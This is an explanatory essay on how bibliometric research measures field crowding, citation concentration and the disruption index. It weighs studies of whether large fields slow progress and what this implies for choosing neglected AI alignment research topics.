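# Field crowding and research impact: what the science of science shows, and what it implies for neglected alignment topics

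## What do researchers count when they measure crowding, novelty and impact?

A researcher can choose a topic on which many others already publish or one on which few or none do. People in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, often lean towards the less crowded topic because they assume one more person counts for more there. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?*, part of a guide for people who want their careers to help others, gives the usual argument that the first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities, so each newcomer finds less to do than the one before. On this view, neglectedness (how few people or resources a problem receives) raises marginal impact, the good that one more researcher or dollar does.

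The science of science can test parts of that argument. It studies research through papers, the references that link them and the careers of the people who write them. Its datasets cover tens of millions of papers, but they record publications and citations. Estimating "good done per researcher" from these takes several steps, each of which can go wrong.

### Where a field begins and ends

To measure how crowded a topic is, researchers first have to decide which papers belong to it. Most large studies rely on a database's classification. The Web of Science, a commercial index of scholarly literature, sorts journals into about 250 subject categories, and its competitor Scopus uses a little over 300 (Waltman and van Eck, 2018, *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*). Each paper then takes the field of its journal, which works badly for journals like *Nature* or *PLOS ONE* that publish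 papers from many fields. An algorithm can instead group papers that cite one another, whatever journal they appear in. The Leiden Ranking of universities uses about 4,000 of these citation clusters. Software can also sort papers by the words in them. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 200 million works, uses both citations and text. It builds clusters from citations, then has a language model name each cluster from the titles and abstracts of its 100 most representative papers.

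The methods for assigning publications to fields often disagree. *Comparing Disciplinary Classifications in SSH* (2025) covers 39,555 publications in the social sciences and humanities for which the authors' department and the journal pointed to different fields. For about a fifth of them, classification by text gave a third field. Citation clusters match specific things, such as species, fairly well, but they match disciplines poorly. *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* (2024) concludes that how scientists cite each other is only weakly related to how they define their fields.

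The same topic can look like an established specialty or a newly crowded one depending on how researchers search for it, as Cheng and Schintler (2026) show in *When AI Classifies*. They searched for "public administration" in two databases and got 160,354 records from the Web of Science and 280,213 from OpenAlex. They then used five methods to find work related to AI within that field, which returned between 133 and 959 papers. The largest set, drawn from titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in the Web of Science, shared only two identifiable papers with the 494 found through OpenAlex's automatic concept tags. (Many OpenAlex records lacked the identifier used for matching, so the true overlap may be larger.) Under OpenAlex's tags, the topic grew steadily from 1980 onwards, while in the Web of Science it took off around 2023.

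Researchers must also choose how narrowly to define a field. Waltman and van Eck call this choice "a normative decision" and use their own discipline as an example. Papers in information science attract fewer citations than papers in the life sciences, so a fair comparison should correct for that. But citation rates also differ between specialties within information science, and between topics within those specialties. Correcting for every such difference would eventually make each paper its own field, leaving nothing to compare.

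Neglectedness has the same problem. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, uses the example of nuclear war. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing it, but only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people in a nuclear winter, so the problem is fairly crowded while one of its solutions is very neglected. A commenter from the biotechnology industry gave a similar example. A start-up that builds sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to a chosen target, can accurately be described as an aptamer company with almost no competitors or as a laboratory test company with a great many. Almost any alignment project likewise looks neglected if its description is specific enough. The low-hanging-fruit argument depends on how many projects compete for the same gains, and no database category is designed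 to group projects that way.

### Field size, citations and who gets them

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) defines field size as the number of papers published in a field in a given year, and uses 241 Web of Science subjects as its fields. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) lists 231,756 biology papers and 5,684 history papers for 2010, so biology was about 41 times larger by this measure.

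This measure counts papers, and it tracks the number of people only loosely. Ten researchers who each write five papers alone produce a field as large as fifty who each write one. It is also coarse. For somebody choosing a project, crowding means many researchers or papers on the same topic at the same time, and a huge field can include topics that few people work on. Chu and Evans concede that progress may now happen at a finer level than their subject categories, and say that studying it at scale would take better ways of classifying papers.

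Raw citation counts are a poor way to compare papers from different fields. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* reports that the median paper on gallium, a topic in chemistry, had 2 citations, while the median paper on genetic recombination had 50.5. Researchers therefore use field-normalised citations, which divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. A paper with 12 citations scores 3 if that average is 4, but 0.5 if it is 24.

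This standard method makes the average score in every field and year exactly 1. If a study normalises within narrow topics, the average paper on a crowded topic and the average paper on a neglected one both score 1, which hides the difference the alignment researcher wanted to see. To show that difference, the study has to normalise within a broader field and compare the topics inside it, but then some of what it finds will reflect how many people work on each topic and can cite its papers.

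A hit paper is one in the top 5% by citations for its field and year, although some studies use 10% or 1%. A field with 2,000 papers in a year has 100 hits, and a field with 40 has two. Again the definition fixes the overall rate, so researchers can use hits to compare kinds of paper within a field but not to compare fields. Whether a paper counts as a hit also depends on how fields are defined. Waltman and van Eck calculated the share of papers in the top 10% for 130 research groups at a large European university, once with the journal categories and once with the 4,000 citation clusters. The two shares differed by more than 5 percentage points for about one group in seven, even though the papers and their citation counts were the same.

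The Gini coefficient measures how unequally citations are spread across a field's papers, which averages and hits don't show. To calculate it, researchers rank the papers from least to most cited and plot the cumulative share of citations against the cumulative share of papers. If all papers have equal citations, the plot is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it falls below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is twice the area between the two lines. For example, if four papers have 1, 1, 2 and 6 citations, the least-cited half holds 20% of the citations, the least-cited three-quarters holds 40%, and the coefficient is 0.4. It would be 0 if the four papers had equal citations and 0.75 if one paper had all ten. In a field with thousands of papers, the coefficient would be close to 1 if one paper had all the citations.

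Chu and Evans report Gini coefficients of around 0.5 in the largest fields. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, get an average of 0.81 for the articles of 15 Nobel laureates, with the less-cited half of the articles receiving 2.7% of the citations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that citations are more unequal among laureates' papers than across whole fields. The laureates' figure counts all the citations an article has ever received from anywhere, whereas Chu and Evans count one year's citations from within the same subject.

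*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) also applies the Gini coefficient to topics, using keywords. For each year, the study counts how many papers have a given term among their most prominent keywords, and a high coefficient means that a few terms dominate. This measure is closer to crowding than citation inequality is. One can be high while the other is low, since researchers could spread evenly over a hundred topics and still all cite the same five papers.

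### The disruption index

A citation count shows how often later authors cite a paper. It does not show whether they treat the paper as a replacement for older work or as an addition to it. The disruption index, also called the CD index, is an attempt to tell these apart. Funk and Owen-Smith introduced it in 2017 for patents, and other researchers soon applied it to papers, as Leibel and Bornmann (2023) recount in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*

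To compute it, one takes a focal paper and sorts the later papers around it into three groups, often with a limit of five years after publication:

- F is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- B is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references and not the focal paper.

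The index is then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

With F = 30, B = 10 and R = 60, this gives (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2. The score would be 1 if every later paper cited the focal paper but none of its references, and −1 if every later paper cited the focal paper along with its references. The reasoning is that when authors cite a new paper and stop citing the work it built on, the new paper has replaced that work.

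The score doesn't reflect scale. F = 3, B = 1 and R = 6 also give 0.2, so a paper with four citations can tie with one that has forty. R is also meant to lower the score of a paper whose sources stay popular without it, but it does this only when the score is positive. In the example, raising R from 60 to 160 lowers D from 0.2 to 0.1. If F and B are swapped, so that the paper scores −0.2, the same increase in R raises the score to −0.1, and the paper looks less like a consolidation of earlier work for no good reason. Leibel and Bornmann consider this inconsistency a significant threat to the index's validity.

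*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) raises the more basic worry that the index infers how ideas are related from citations, which authors include for all sorts of reasons. If five of the thirty authors in group F had added a well-known older reference out of courtesy, F would be 25, B would be 15, and the score would drop by half to 0.1, though the science would be the same. Missing data can distort the score even more. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) points out that a paper whose reference list is missing from the database scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. This problem is central to a dispute over whether science has become less disruptive. Some later work, such as *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), computes the index only for papers with at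 least one reference and one citation.

Disruption differs from novelty. Researchers usually score novelty from the reference list alone, for instance by looking for atypical combinations, which are pairs of sources that authors cite together less often than chance would predict. A paper can therefore be novel when it is published but never disrupt anything, because nobody takes it up. It is also unclear which kind of novelty is associated with disruption. Leibel and Bornmann describe one study in which new methods were associated with higher disruption scores and new theories with lower ones. In another study they describe, theoretical originality, as rated by the researchers themselves, was associated with higher scores, but methodological originality was not.

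### What "impact" can mean

When someone says a neglected topic offers more impact, they could mean attention from other scientists, scientific value, practical benefit, or the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Citations measure attention and are an uncertain proxy for the other three.

Researchers can also cite work to criticize it. The retracted claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism has drawn many citations, and so has cold fusion.

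The best evidence on how well citations track scientific value comes from *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022). It compares normalised citations with provisional expert scores for 87,739 journal articles in 34 subject areas. The scores came from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research, in which over a thousand experts grade work for originality, significance and rigour. The correlation was positive in every area, but it ranged from 0.02 in the weakest to 0.57 in chemistry, with mathematics at 0.35. Chemistry's correlation fell to 0.40 under a different scheme for sorting papers into fields. In every area, at least one of the 25 most-cited articles did not receive the top grade.

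So citations carry some information about quality, in some fields a fair amount, but they are a poor guide to any single paper. Even these correlations deserve a little distrust. Academics submitted what they considered their best work, so weak papers are scarce in the sample. Each expert had about 370 outputs to score in roughly a year. In 11 of the subject panels, experts who disagreed could look at citation data, which would bring the two measures closer together. *Science of science* (2022), a paper on citation models, adds that nobody can observe quality directly, so agreement between citations and reviewers does not prove that either one measures it.

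Practical benefit is harder to see in the data. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (2025) lists some of the available traces, including citations in policy documents, citations in patents and mentions in the news. These traces are sparse. According to the figures in *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), about 6.5% of papers from 2010 had been cited in a policy document, compared with 0.8% of papers from 2019, presumably because policy writers take years to get to a paper. Over the whole dataset, the share for mathematics and computer science was 0.9%. These traces also measure attention from officials, inventors and journalists, which can miss practical benefit. If an AI company built a safety technique into its training process and told no one, the technique would work without appearing in any of these counts.

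The choice between a busy topic and an empty one depends mostly on counterfactual impact, and this is where citations may mislead most. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that several people tend to make the same scientific discovery independently, so it would have arrived without any particular one of them. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this on large-scale citation data and concluded that breakthroughs do come in multiples. Their method, which relies on the logic of the disruption index, counts papers as multiples when they independently displace the same older reference. But two papers can displace the same reference without containing the same discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) offers more direct evidence. Of 80 papers annotated for the study, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries whose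 text refers to the rival work. Another 30 were cases of one team spreading a finding over several publications, which has no bearing on whether somebody else would have made the discovery.

None of this shows how often discoveries would have been made anyway. A rival's paper also doesn't make a result worthless, since independent confirmation and early answers both have value. But a team that publishes three months before its rivals on a busy topic may collect hundreds of citations for something the world would have had three months later. On an empty topic, the same result might have taken another ten years to appear, or it might have been one that nobody would have missed.

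## Do the central papers of a field change more slowly when the field is large?

A field's canon is its most-cited papers, the ones any member ought to know. Chu and Evans argue that new papers push older ones out of the canon more slowly as more people join the field. If extra researchers kept a crowded field moving, the canon should change faster instead. Chu and Evans used 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, and the 1.8 billion citations among them. For each of 241 Web of Science subjects, they compared years with few published papers to years with many.

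The patterns they found are strong. It is much less clear how far field size causes them.

### Why a flood of papers might protect the old ones

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. The first is overload. Readers and reviewers who face thousands of new papers a year can't judge each one on its merits, so they place it by its resemblance to well-known papers. An idea that resembles nothing familiar is then harder to get past reviewers, and less likely to find readers if it does get through. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of famous papers, which they cite to show where the work belongs. New papers therefore disproportionately cite the papers that are already the most cited.

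The other mechanism is interference between new ideas, which Chu and Evans explain with a sandpile model. If grains fall one at a time and the pile settles in between, it builds up to a state in which a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If the grains fall quickly, many small avalanches run into one another and none gets far. New ideas often spread similarly. A few people cite a paper, their readers find it in the reference list, and some of those readers cite it in turn. When too many ideas start to spread at once, each may reach only a small part of the field. This could happen even if every reader were open to new ideas.

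From these mechanisms they derived six predictions about years in which a field publishes many papers:

- New citations go more heavily to the most-cited papers.
- The list of most-cited papers changes less from one year to the next.
- A new paper has a smaller chance of ever joining the canon.
- The papers that do join it don't get there by a gradual climb.
- A larger share of new papers develop existing ideas, and a smaller share disrupt them.
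- A new paper is less likely to be highly disruptive.

All six predictions held in the data, but they overlap, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. If the same papers stay at the top year after year, few other papers can join them. The two predictions about disruption also use the same index.

### What happened as fields grew

Chu and Evans measured turnover by comparing the order of the 50 most-cited papers in each subject and year with their order a year later. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The predicted correlation rises from 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000.

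In fields with about 100,000 new papers a year, the top 1% most-cited papers hold their places because they receive, on average, as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just below the top 1% receive about 17% fewer each year, and those at the fifth percentile and below receive closer to 25% fewer. In small fields, annual citations to the most-cited papers fall at much the same rate as citations to the rest.

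New papers that reach the top also get there faster in large fields. Among papers from 1980 that ever entered the top 0.1% of their field, the predicted median time to get there was nine years if the field published 1,000 papers that year, and less than one year if it published 100,000. Chu and Evans take this as a sign that papers in large fields no longer rise by spreading gradually through other papers' reference lists, since that would take more than a few months. A more favourable reading is that large fields recognise important work quickly. The two figures also compare different subjects in a single year, and subjects differ in how fast their members publish and cite.

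The share of papers with a disruption index above 0 falls from 49% in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year to 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. For papers in the top 5% of disruption scores across the whole dataset, the shares are 8.8%, 3.6% and 0.6%. At these rates, the largest field still produces more highly disruptive papers a year than the smallest, about 600 compared with 88. Over time, however, *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that the yearly count of papers scoring above 0.3 stayed stable from 1965 to 2020 while total output grew rapidly. For impact per researcher, the share matters more than the number, provided the index measures something real. That is in doubt, because *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) attributes the index's drift towards 0 to the growing volume of citations.

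Chu and Evans illustrate the concentration of citations with electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject in their data:

| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

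Some of this change is probably arithmetic. Many papers get no citations in a given year, and counting them would leave the bottom half with almost nothing, so a share of 43.7% suggests that the calculation excludes uncited papers. If every paper in the bottom half had exactly one citation, the average cited paper had only 1.14 that year, and citations can't be very unequal when nearly every paper has just one. At 50,000 papers a year, the same assumption gives an average of nearly 2.5, so citations can be much more unequal. The change from 50,000 to 100,000 papers is harder to explain this way, because the bottom half's share hardly moved while the share of the top 0.1% rose from 3.5% to 5.7%.

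### Size or age?

Fields tend to grow as they get older, so a pattern that appears to depend on size may depend on age instead. Chu and Evans suggest that a young field could try various approaches until it settles on a productive set of founding papers, then grow because those papers gave people so much to do. In that case the stable canon would cause the growth, a possibility they say they cannot rule out directly.

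Factors other than size could also slow a field's turnover. Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), a news report on their paper, mentions two popular explanations for scientific stagnation: earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or newcomers must learn more before they can contribute. Either could have this effect as a field ages, even if it never grew.

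In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans try to separate size from age with a regression that has subject fixed effects, so it compares each subject only with itself in other years. This removes permanent differences between subjects such as surgery and mathematics. The regression also controls for the calendar year. With these controls, a tenfold rise in yearly papers adds 0.09 to the rank correlation of the top 50.

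In the headline result, the correlation rises by 0.49, from 0.25 to 0.74, across a hundredfold difference in field size. On this estimate, size accounts for 0.18 of that rise, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect disappears.

Each calendar year adds 0.006 in the same regression, so a tenfold increase in size adds about as much as 15 years of ageing. Few fields grow tenfold in 15 years, since that takes growth of about 17% a year. A field growing at 5% a year takes 47 years to grow tenfold, and ageing would add about 0.28 over that time, three times as much as the increase in size. On Chu and Evans's estimates, then, the passage of time explains more of the slowdown in turnover among an ordinary field's central papers than the field's growth does.

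The size effect survives some reasonable checks. It stays at 0.09 when the regression adjusts for each year separately instead of assuming a steady trend, so it isn't caused by something that affected all subjects in the same year, such as a new search engine. In biochemistry and molecular biology, the correlation between size and year is only 0.32, which makes the two easier to tell apart, and the same citation patterns appear there. The checks can't rule out uneven ageing, however. If some subjects matured faster than others and also grew faster for that reason, the effect of maturing would show up in the regression as an effect of size.

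Chu and Evans also tested whether individual authors change their citation habits as a field grows, or whether the canon hardens only because newcomers replace people who trained in a small field and still read widely. They studied electrical engineering using author fixed effects, which compare the same person's citations at different times. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1% or top 1%, and about 2 points less likely to go to one in the bottom half. In a version without author fixed effects, the field's current size mattered 16 to 30 times as much as its size when the author started publishing.

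So experienced researchers shift towards the canon, and a change of generations can't be the whole explanation. However, the shift within individual authors is modest, at roughly a quarter of the change across the field. When electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of all citations going to the top 1% of papers rose by about 8 percentage points. The test also covers only this one subject.

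Other studies mostly confirm a slowdown over time without isolating the effect of field size. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies of trends in disruption. One, of 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences, found that turnover in core concepts fell by about 16% between 1965 and 2016. This is useful support because it concerns concepts rather than lists of cited papers. Another, of 175 fields, found that disruption was highest while a field was forming and declined as it matured. A field's age could explain that pattern at least as well as its size.

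*Research Explosion* (He, Sun and Lu, 2023) comes closer to testing the effect of size. It relates the citations of 60.8 million papers to the total number of papers in all of science up to the year each was published. That total is the same for every paper from a given year, so it is really a measure of time. As it rose, papers in 15 of 20 fields received fewer citations in their first five years, after adjusting for the kind of references they contained. The five exceptions include engineering, biology, chemistry and materials science, which are four of the five largest fields in the data.

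### Would the top 50 look steadier anyway?

If a field grew and nobody changed how they read or cited, the rank correlation of its top 50 papers would probably still rise, for two reasons.

Chu and Evans always take the top 50 papers, so their list covers a smaller share of a large field than of a small one. Fifty papers equal 5% of a year's output in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, but 0.05% in one that publishes 100,000. The very top of a ranking is usually its most stable part. *Dynamics of ranking* (2021), which compares many kinds of ranking, including one of universities, reports that most have a stable top, but only those that rarely admit new members are also stable lower down.

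High citation counts are also less noisy in relative terms. If two papers in a small field can expect 10 and 12 citations a year, and citations arrive independently, the weaker paper will come out ahead by luck in about three years out of ten. If the field grows a hundredfold and the papers can expect 1,000 and 1,200 citations, that will almost never happen, even though readers favour the stronger paper by the same ratio. Real citations aren't independent, since authors copy one another, so actual counts vary more than this, but larger counts are still less noisy in relative terms.

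Noise may also exaggerate the findings about fading papers. A paper that makes the top 1% partly through a lucky year will tend to fall back the next year, and luck matters more where citation counts are small. The most-cited papers in small fields would then seem to fade faster than they really do.

Subject fixed effects don't solve either problem, because both get worse within each subject as it grows. The 0.09 may therefore be too high, but it's hard to say by how much. Chu and Evans have put their yearly figures for each subject online, including the rank correlations and Gini coefficients, so anyone can rerun the regressions. But correcting for noise or using a list that grows with the field would require the citation counts of individual papers, which belong to the company that runs the Web of Science.

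Chu and Evans's other measures are less exposed to the thin-slice problem, because the top 0.1% and top 1% grow with the field and the author comparison concerns individual citations. *Science is getting harder*, a research review, points out a different problem with lists of the most-cited papers of all time. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so new ones may never catch up even if discoveries are as big as ever. These measures mostly avoid that problem too, because Chu and Evans rank papers by their citations in a single year, so citations from earlier years don't count.

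A paper may also stay at the top because it describes a method that more and more scientists use, rather than because ideas have stalled. The most-cited paper in all of science, in a 2014 analysis, was a 1951 paper on measuring protein. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021), an editorial about the study, considers the methods explanation but rejects it for physics, because the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not methods papers and one of them helped its author win a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. The explanation fits molecular biology much better. Chu and Evans report that the same 1976 paper has been the field's most cited every year since 1982, and it too describes a way to measure protein. They concede that hardly anyone would call molecular biology stagnant.

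Fast turnover in a small field also doesn't necessarily mean progress. The 50 most-cited papers might change every year because researchers adopt new ideas quickly, or because they have never agreed on what matters.

### Are citations becoming more concentrated at all?

In *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) found that citations became less concentrated as science grew, the reverse of what we would expect if large fields send a growing share of their citations to a few papers. They were responding to Evans's earlier argument that online journals lead researchers to cite a narrower set of articles. Their data covered more than 27 million papers. One of their measures was the share of a year's papers needed to account for 80% of the citations those papers receive within two years, so a higher share means a more even spread. This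 share rose from 24% for papers from 1990 to 33% for papers from 2005 in medicine, and from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering. In the social sciences it doubled from 14% in 1956 to 28% in 2005.

A large exception is that citations in medicine and the natural sciences became more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990, which is more than half of the period that Chu and Evans studied.

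The two teams also measured different things. Larivière and colleagues looked at how evenly early citations were spread among papers published in one year, whereas Chu and Evans looked at how evenly the citations made in one year were spread among papers of every age. Both can be right, because new papers' small share of citations may be spread more evenly among them while a protein assay paper from 1976 remains at the top of the citation ranking.

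Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, tried both ways of counting on papers from 1980 to 2020, each with and without uncited papers. With uncited papers included, the Gini coefficient fell by 5% to 8% under either method. Without them, it fell slightly or stayed flat when they followed a year's papers forward, and rose by 4% to 7% when they looked back from a year's citations. The one combination that showed an increase is also the closest to what Chu and Evans seem to have done. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the increase to papers that would once have gone uncited but pick up a single citation as the literature grows. These papers enter the calculation at the bottom and make the rest look more unequal. In the forward count, the top 1% of papers kept a steady share of about 10% of citations.

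Even the fall in concentration may not be real. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, simulated a literature in which preferences never change. They sorted papers into four tiers and made each paper four times as likely to attract a citation as a paper in the tier below. When the numbers of papers and citations grew as they had in reality, the Gini coefficient fell. After they corrected for this bias, real citation inequality was roughly stable from 1996 to 2014, and most of the differences between broad fields disappeared.

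This weakens the evidence from Larivière and colleagues, but it also makes it risky to compare Gini coefficients between small and large fields, as Chu and Evans do. The claim that citations concentrate as fields grow is therefore the weakest part of Chu and Evans's case. Their finding that the most-cited papers change more slowly in large fields doesn't depend on it, because inequality can stay the same whether or not the top papers change.

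### Two simulations and the question of subfields

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) come closest to a replication in *The Gerontocratization of Science*. They built 16 datasets covering 1980 to 2019, most of them for narrower areas than a Web of Science subject, such as cryptography, speech recognition and food security. In all 16, the top 50 became steadier from year to year. The papers that together received 80% of a year's citations also became a smaller share of the literature, and their average age rose by almost five years. Citation inequality increased more in areas that grew faster. Like the original results, these are trends over time, and the top-50 list has the same weaknesses.

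Houssard and colleagues also built a model to see what growth can do by itself. Each new paper takes 80% of its references from papers that already have citations, in proportion to how many they have, and the other 20% at random from recent uncited papers. These rules stay fixed, but the ranking of the most-cited papers becomes more stable when the literature grows faster. This happens because new papers are cited too rarely to catch up with established ones, even though the model includes no overloaded readers or bias against new ideas. Houssard and colleagues note that they haven't measured how much of the real trend this explains. The model also concerns the speed of growth more than size, since fast growth produced more concentration than slow growth even when the literature ended up equally large. The founding papers of a small topic that grows very quickly could therefore also stay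 the most cited.

In another simulation, a larger literature had more turnover. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, simulated what happens when authors cite papers that support their argument but didn't influence them. The simulated authors can read 120 papers and cite 40. They choose what to read partly by citation counts, cite the papers they judge good enough, and fill the remaining places with papers that support their argument. When the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.49 to 0.64, as the overload mechanism would suggest. But churn also rose, by 26%, because a larger literature contains more good papers, so authors with slightly different interests can swap one for another.

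This is weaker counter-evidence than it sounds. Churn here is the number of papers that one author cites and the previous author did not, which rose from about 23 to 28. It measures how varied reference lists are, and it could rise while the most-cited papers stayed the same. The simulated literature is also fixed from the start, so there are no new papers that could displace the old ones. The model does show that citations can become more unequal while reference lists become more varied, so Chu and Evans's findings on concentration can't substitute for evidence about turnover.

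For a researcher choosing a topic, the size of the areas these studies examined matters more than the points above. Chu and Evans argue that the subjects they studied are real communities with their own departments, journals and reading lists. The areas that Houssard and colleagues studied are narrower, but most still contain around 100,000 papers, far more than any topic people would call neglected. Someone who leaves a crowded alignment topic for an empty one will probably stay in the same large field, with the same overloaded reviewers and readers. If those readers judge new work by its resemblance to famous papers, they could be less receptive to a paper on a topic few of them recognise than to one on the crowded topic.

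## Are papers becoming less disruptive, or is the measure at fault?

Chu and Evans used the disruption index to find that large fields publish a smaller share of disruptive papers. The more famous claim that science as a whole has become much less disruptive since 1945 rests on the same index. Critics of that claim have found several ways the index can fall without science becoming less disruptive, and some of them would also make large fields look less disruptive than small ones.

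### A fall in every research area

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, computed the index for 25 million Web of Science papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They counted citations from the first five years after publication. The average score fell in all four broad research areas. It dropped from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. For drug and medical patents, it dropped from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers barely changed.

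Park and colleagues also looked for signs of declining disruptiveness in the words of titles, since work that breaks with the past may need new vocabulary. They divided the number of different words in a year's titles by the total number of words. This ratio fell by between 76.5% (social sciences) and 88% (technology). New pairs of words also became rarer. The most common verbs changed from ones like "produce", "determine" and "measure" to ones like "improve", "enhance" and "associate".

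These checks are weaker than they look. The ratio of distinct words to total words falls as the number of titles grows, because common words repeat, even if authors are as inventive as ever. New word pairs also become rarer, because there are more earlier titles that could contain them. The change in verbs doesn't have this problem, but it might only reflect fashions in how scientists write titles.

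### Papers with no recorded references

Holst and colleagues start from papers whose reference lists are missing from the database. Any such paper scores 1 once someone cites it, because no later paper can fall into B or R.

A bug in Park and colleagues' plotting software dropped the highest values from their charts of the distribution of scores, so the charts did not show a spike at 1. The spike contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, which were still counted in the averages.

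Those papers are only about 4% of the total, but they can move the average a lot because most other papers score close to 0. Suppose that papers with recorded references average 0.03 every year. If 30% of one year's papers have no recorded references, that year's average is 0.32. If the share later drops to 4%, the average drops to 0.07, even though only the quality of the records has changed.

When Holst and colleagues removed every paper with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. This test removes slightly too much, because a paper with a complete reference list can also score 1. But in SciSciNet, a free database they used as a check, 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. They looked at the originals of 100 of these, chosen at random, and found that 93 did contain references. Because entries with missing references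 become rarer over time, Holst and colleagues conclude that the falling average mostly reflects improvements in the databases.

*Nature* published the critique in August 2026 under a milder title than the 2024 draft's, saying that such artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still says in a statement that almost the entire decline disappears. It adds that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking.

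### How much of the decline is left

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, repeated the analysis on SciSciNet without the papers that lack references. They ranked the remaining papers by score, and the average rank still fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. The same method gives a rise of 13.56 percentile points for the share of women on research teams and 27.96 for team size. But percentiles can make a small change look large, because most papers score close to 0 and a tiny drop in score takes a paper below many others.

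Holst and colleagues modified Park and colleagues' original regression by adding a variable for papers with no recorded references. Park and colleagues ran this version on their Web of Science data and found that the disruption index fell by 0.082 from 1945 to 2010. They also point out that the critics' supplementary table shows a statistically significant decline, which the critique doesn't discuss.

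So a decline remains, but it is only about a fifth as large as the original falls of 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The comparison is rough because the regression also holds constant things like the number of references. Park and colleagues call the remaining decline large because it is close to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. One could equally conclude that the index hardly separates Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones.

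The reply is more convincing about the critics' data. About a fifth of the SciSciNet sample isn't research, including millions of editorials, obituaries and book reviews, and 456 *For Dummies* guides. The share of such material fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010, so the share of entries without references would have fallen even if the database had made no errors. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked by hand, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues had excluded the other three from their study. The figure of 93 in 100 is therefore weak evidence about the data behind the original paper.

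This doesn't show that the original averages were right, though. The 972,161 papers were in the Web of Science data, and removing them nearly flattened the curve. Park and colleagues defend keeping papers without references because some landmark papers cite nothing, such as Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography. But keeping them gives Gabor's paper the same score as any paper whose reference list is missing from the data. The Economist reports that the two sides also disagree about whether the critics reconstructed the Web of Science data properly.

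INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that more than 100 independent studies have now documented a decline. Some use no citation data, which makes them useful support, but many others use the same index or a variant of it and so may share its faults. Park, Leahey and Funk also co-wrote the inventory of these studies by Wu and colleagues. The inventory includes the critique by Holst and colleagues because the critique's regressions show a decline.

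### Longer reference lists

The index can also fall when the records are complete. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, blame the growing number of citations that researchers make. The average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. To show why this matters, they rewrite the index as

D = [(F − B) / (F + B)] ÷ [1 + R / (F + B)]

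The first bracket covers only the papers that cite the focal paper, and it always lies between −1 and 1. R appears only in the second bracket, which has no upper limit. As R grows, the score moves towards 0. A longer reference list tends to increase R because it gives later authors more sources they might cite without citing the focal paper, and a single famous source can add thousands of papers to R.

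Having more papers doesn't have this effect by itself. If twice as many papers appear and everyone cites as before, F, B and R all double and D stays the same. Petersen and colleagues tested this on simulated literatures that grew by 3.3% a year. When every paper had 25 references, the average score rose. When reference lists lengthened by 1.8% a year, the score fell about as fast as in real data, and it stopped falling once they capped the lists at 25.

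In a later paper, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, the same team analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. After adjusting for the length of reference lists, they found that disruptiveness rose slightly from 2005 to 2015.

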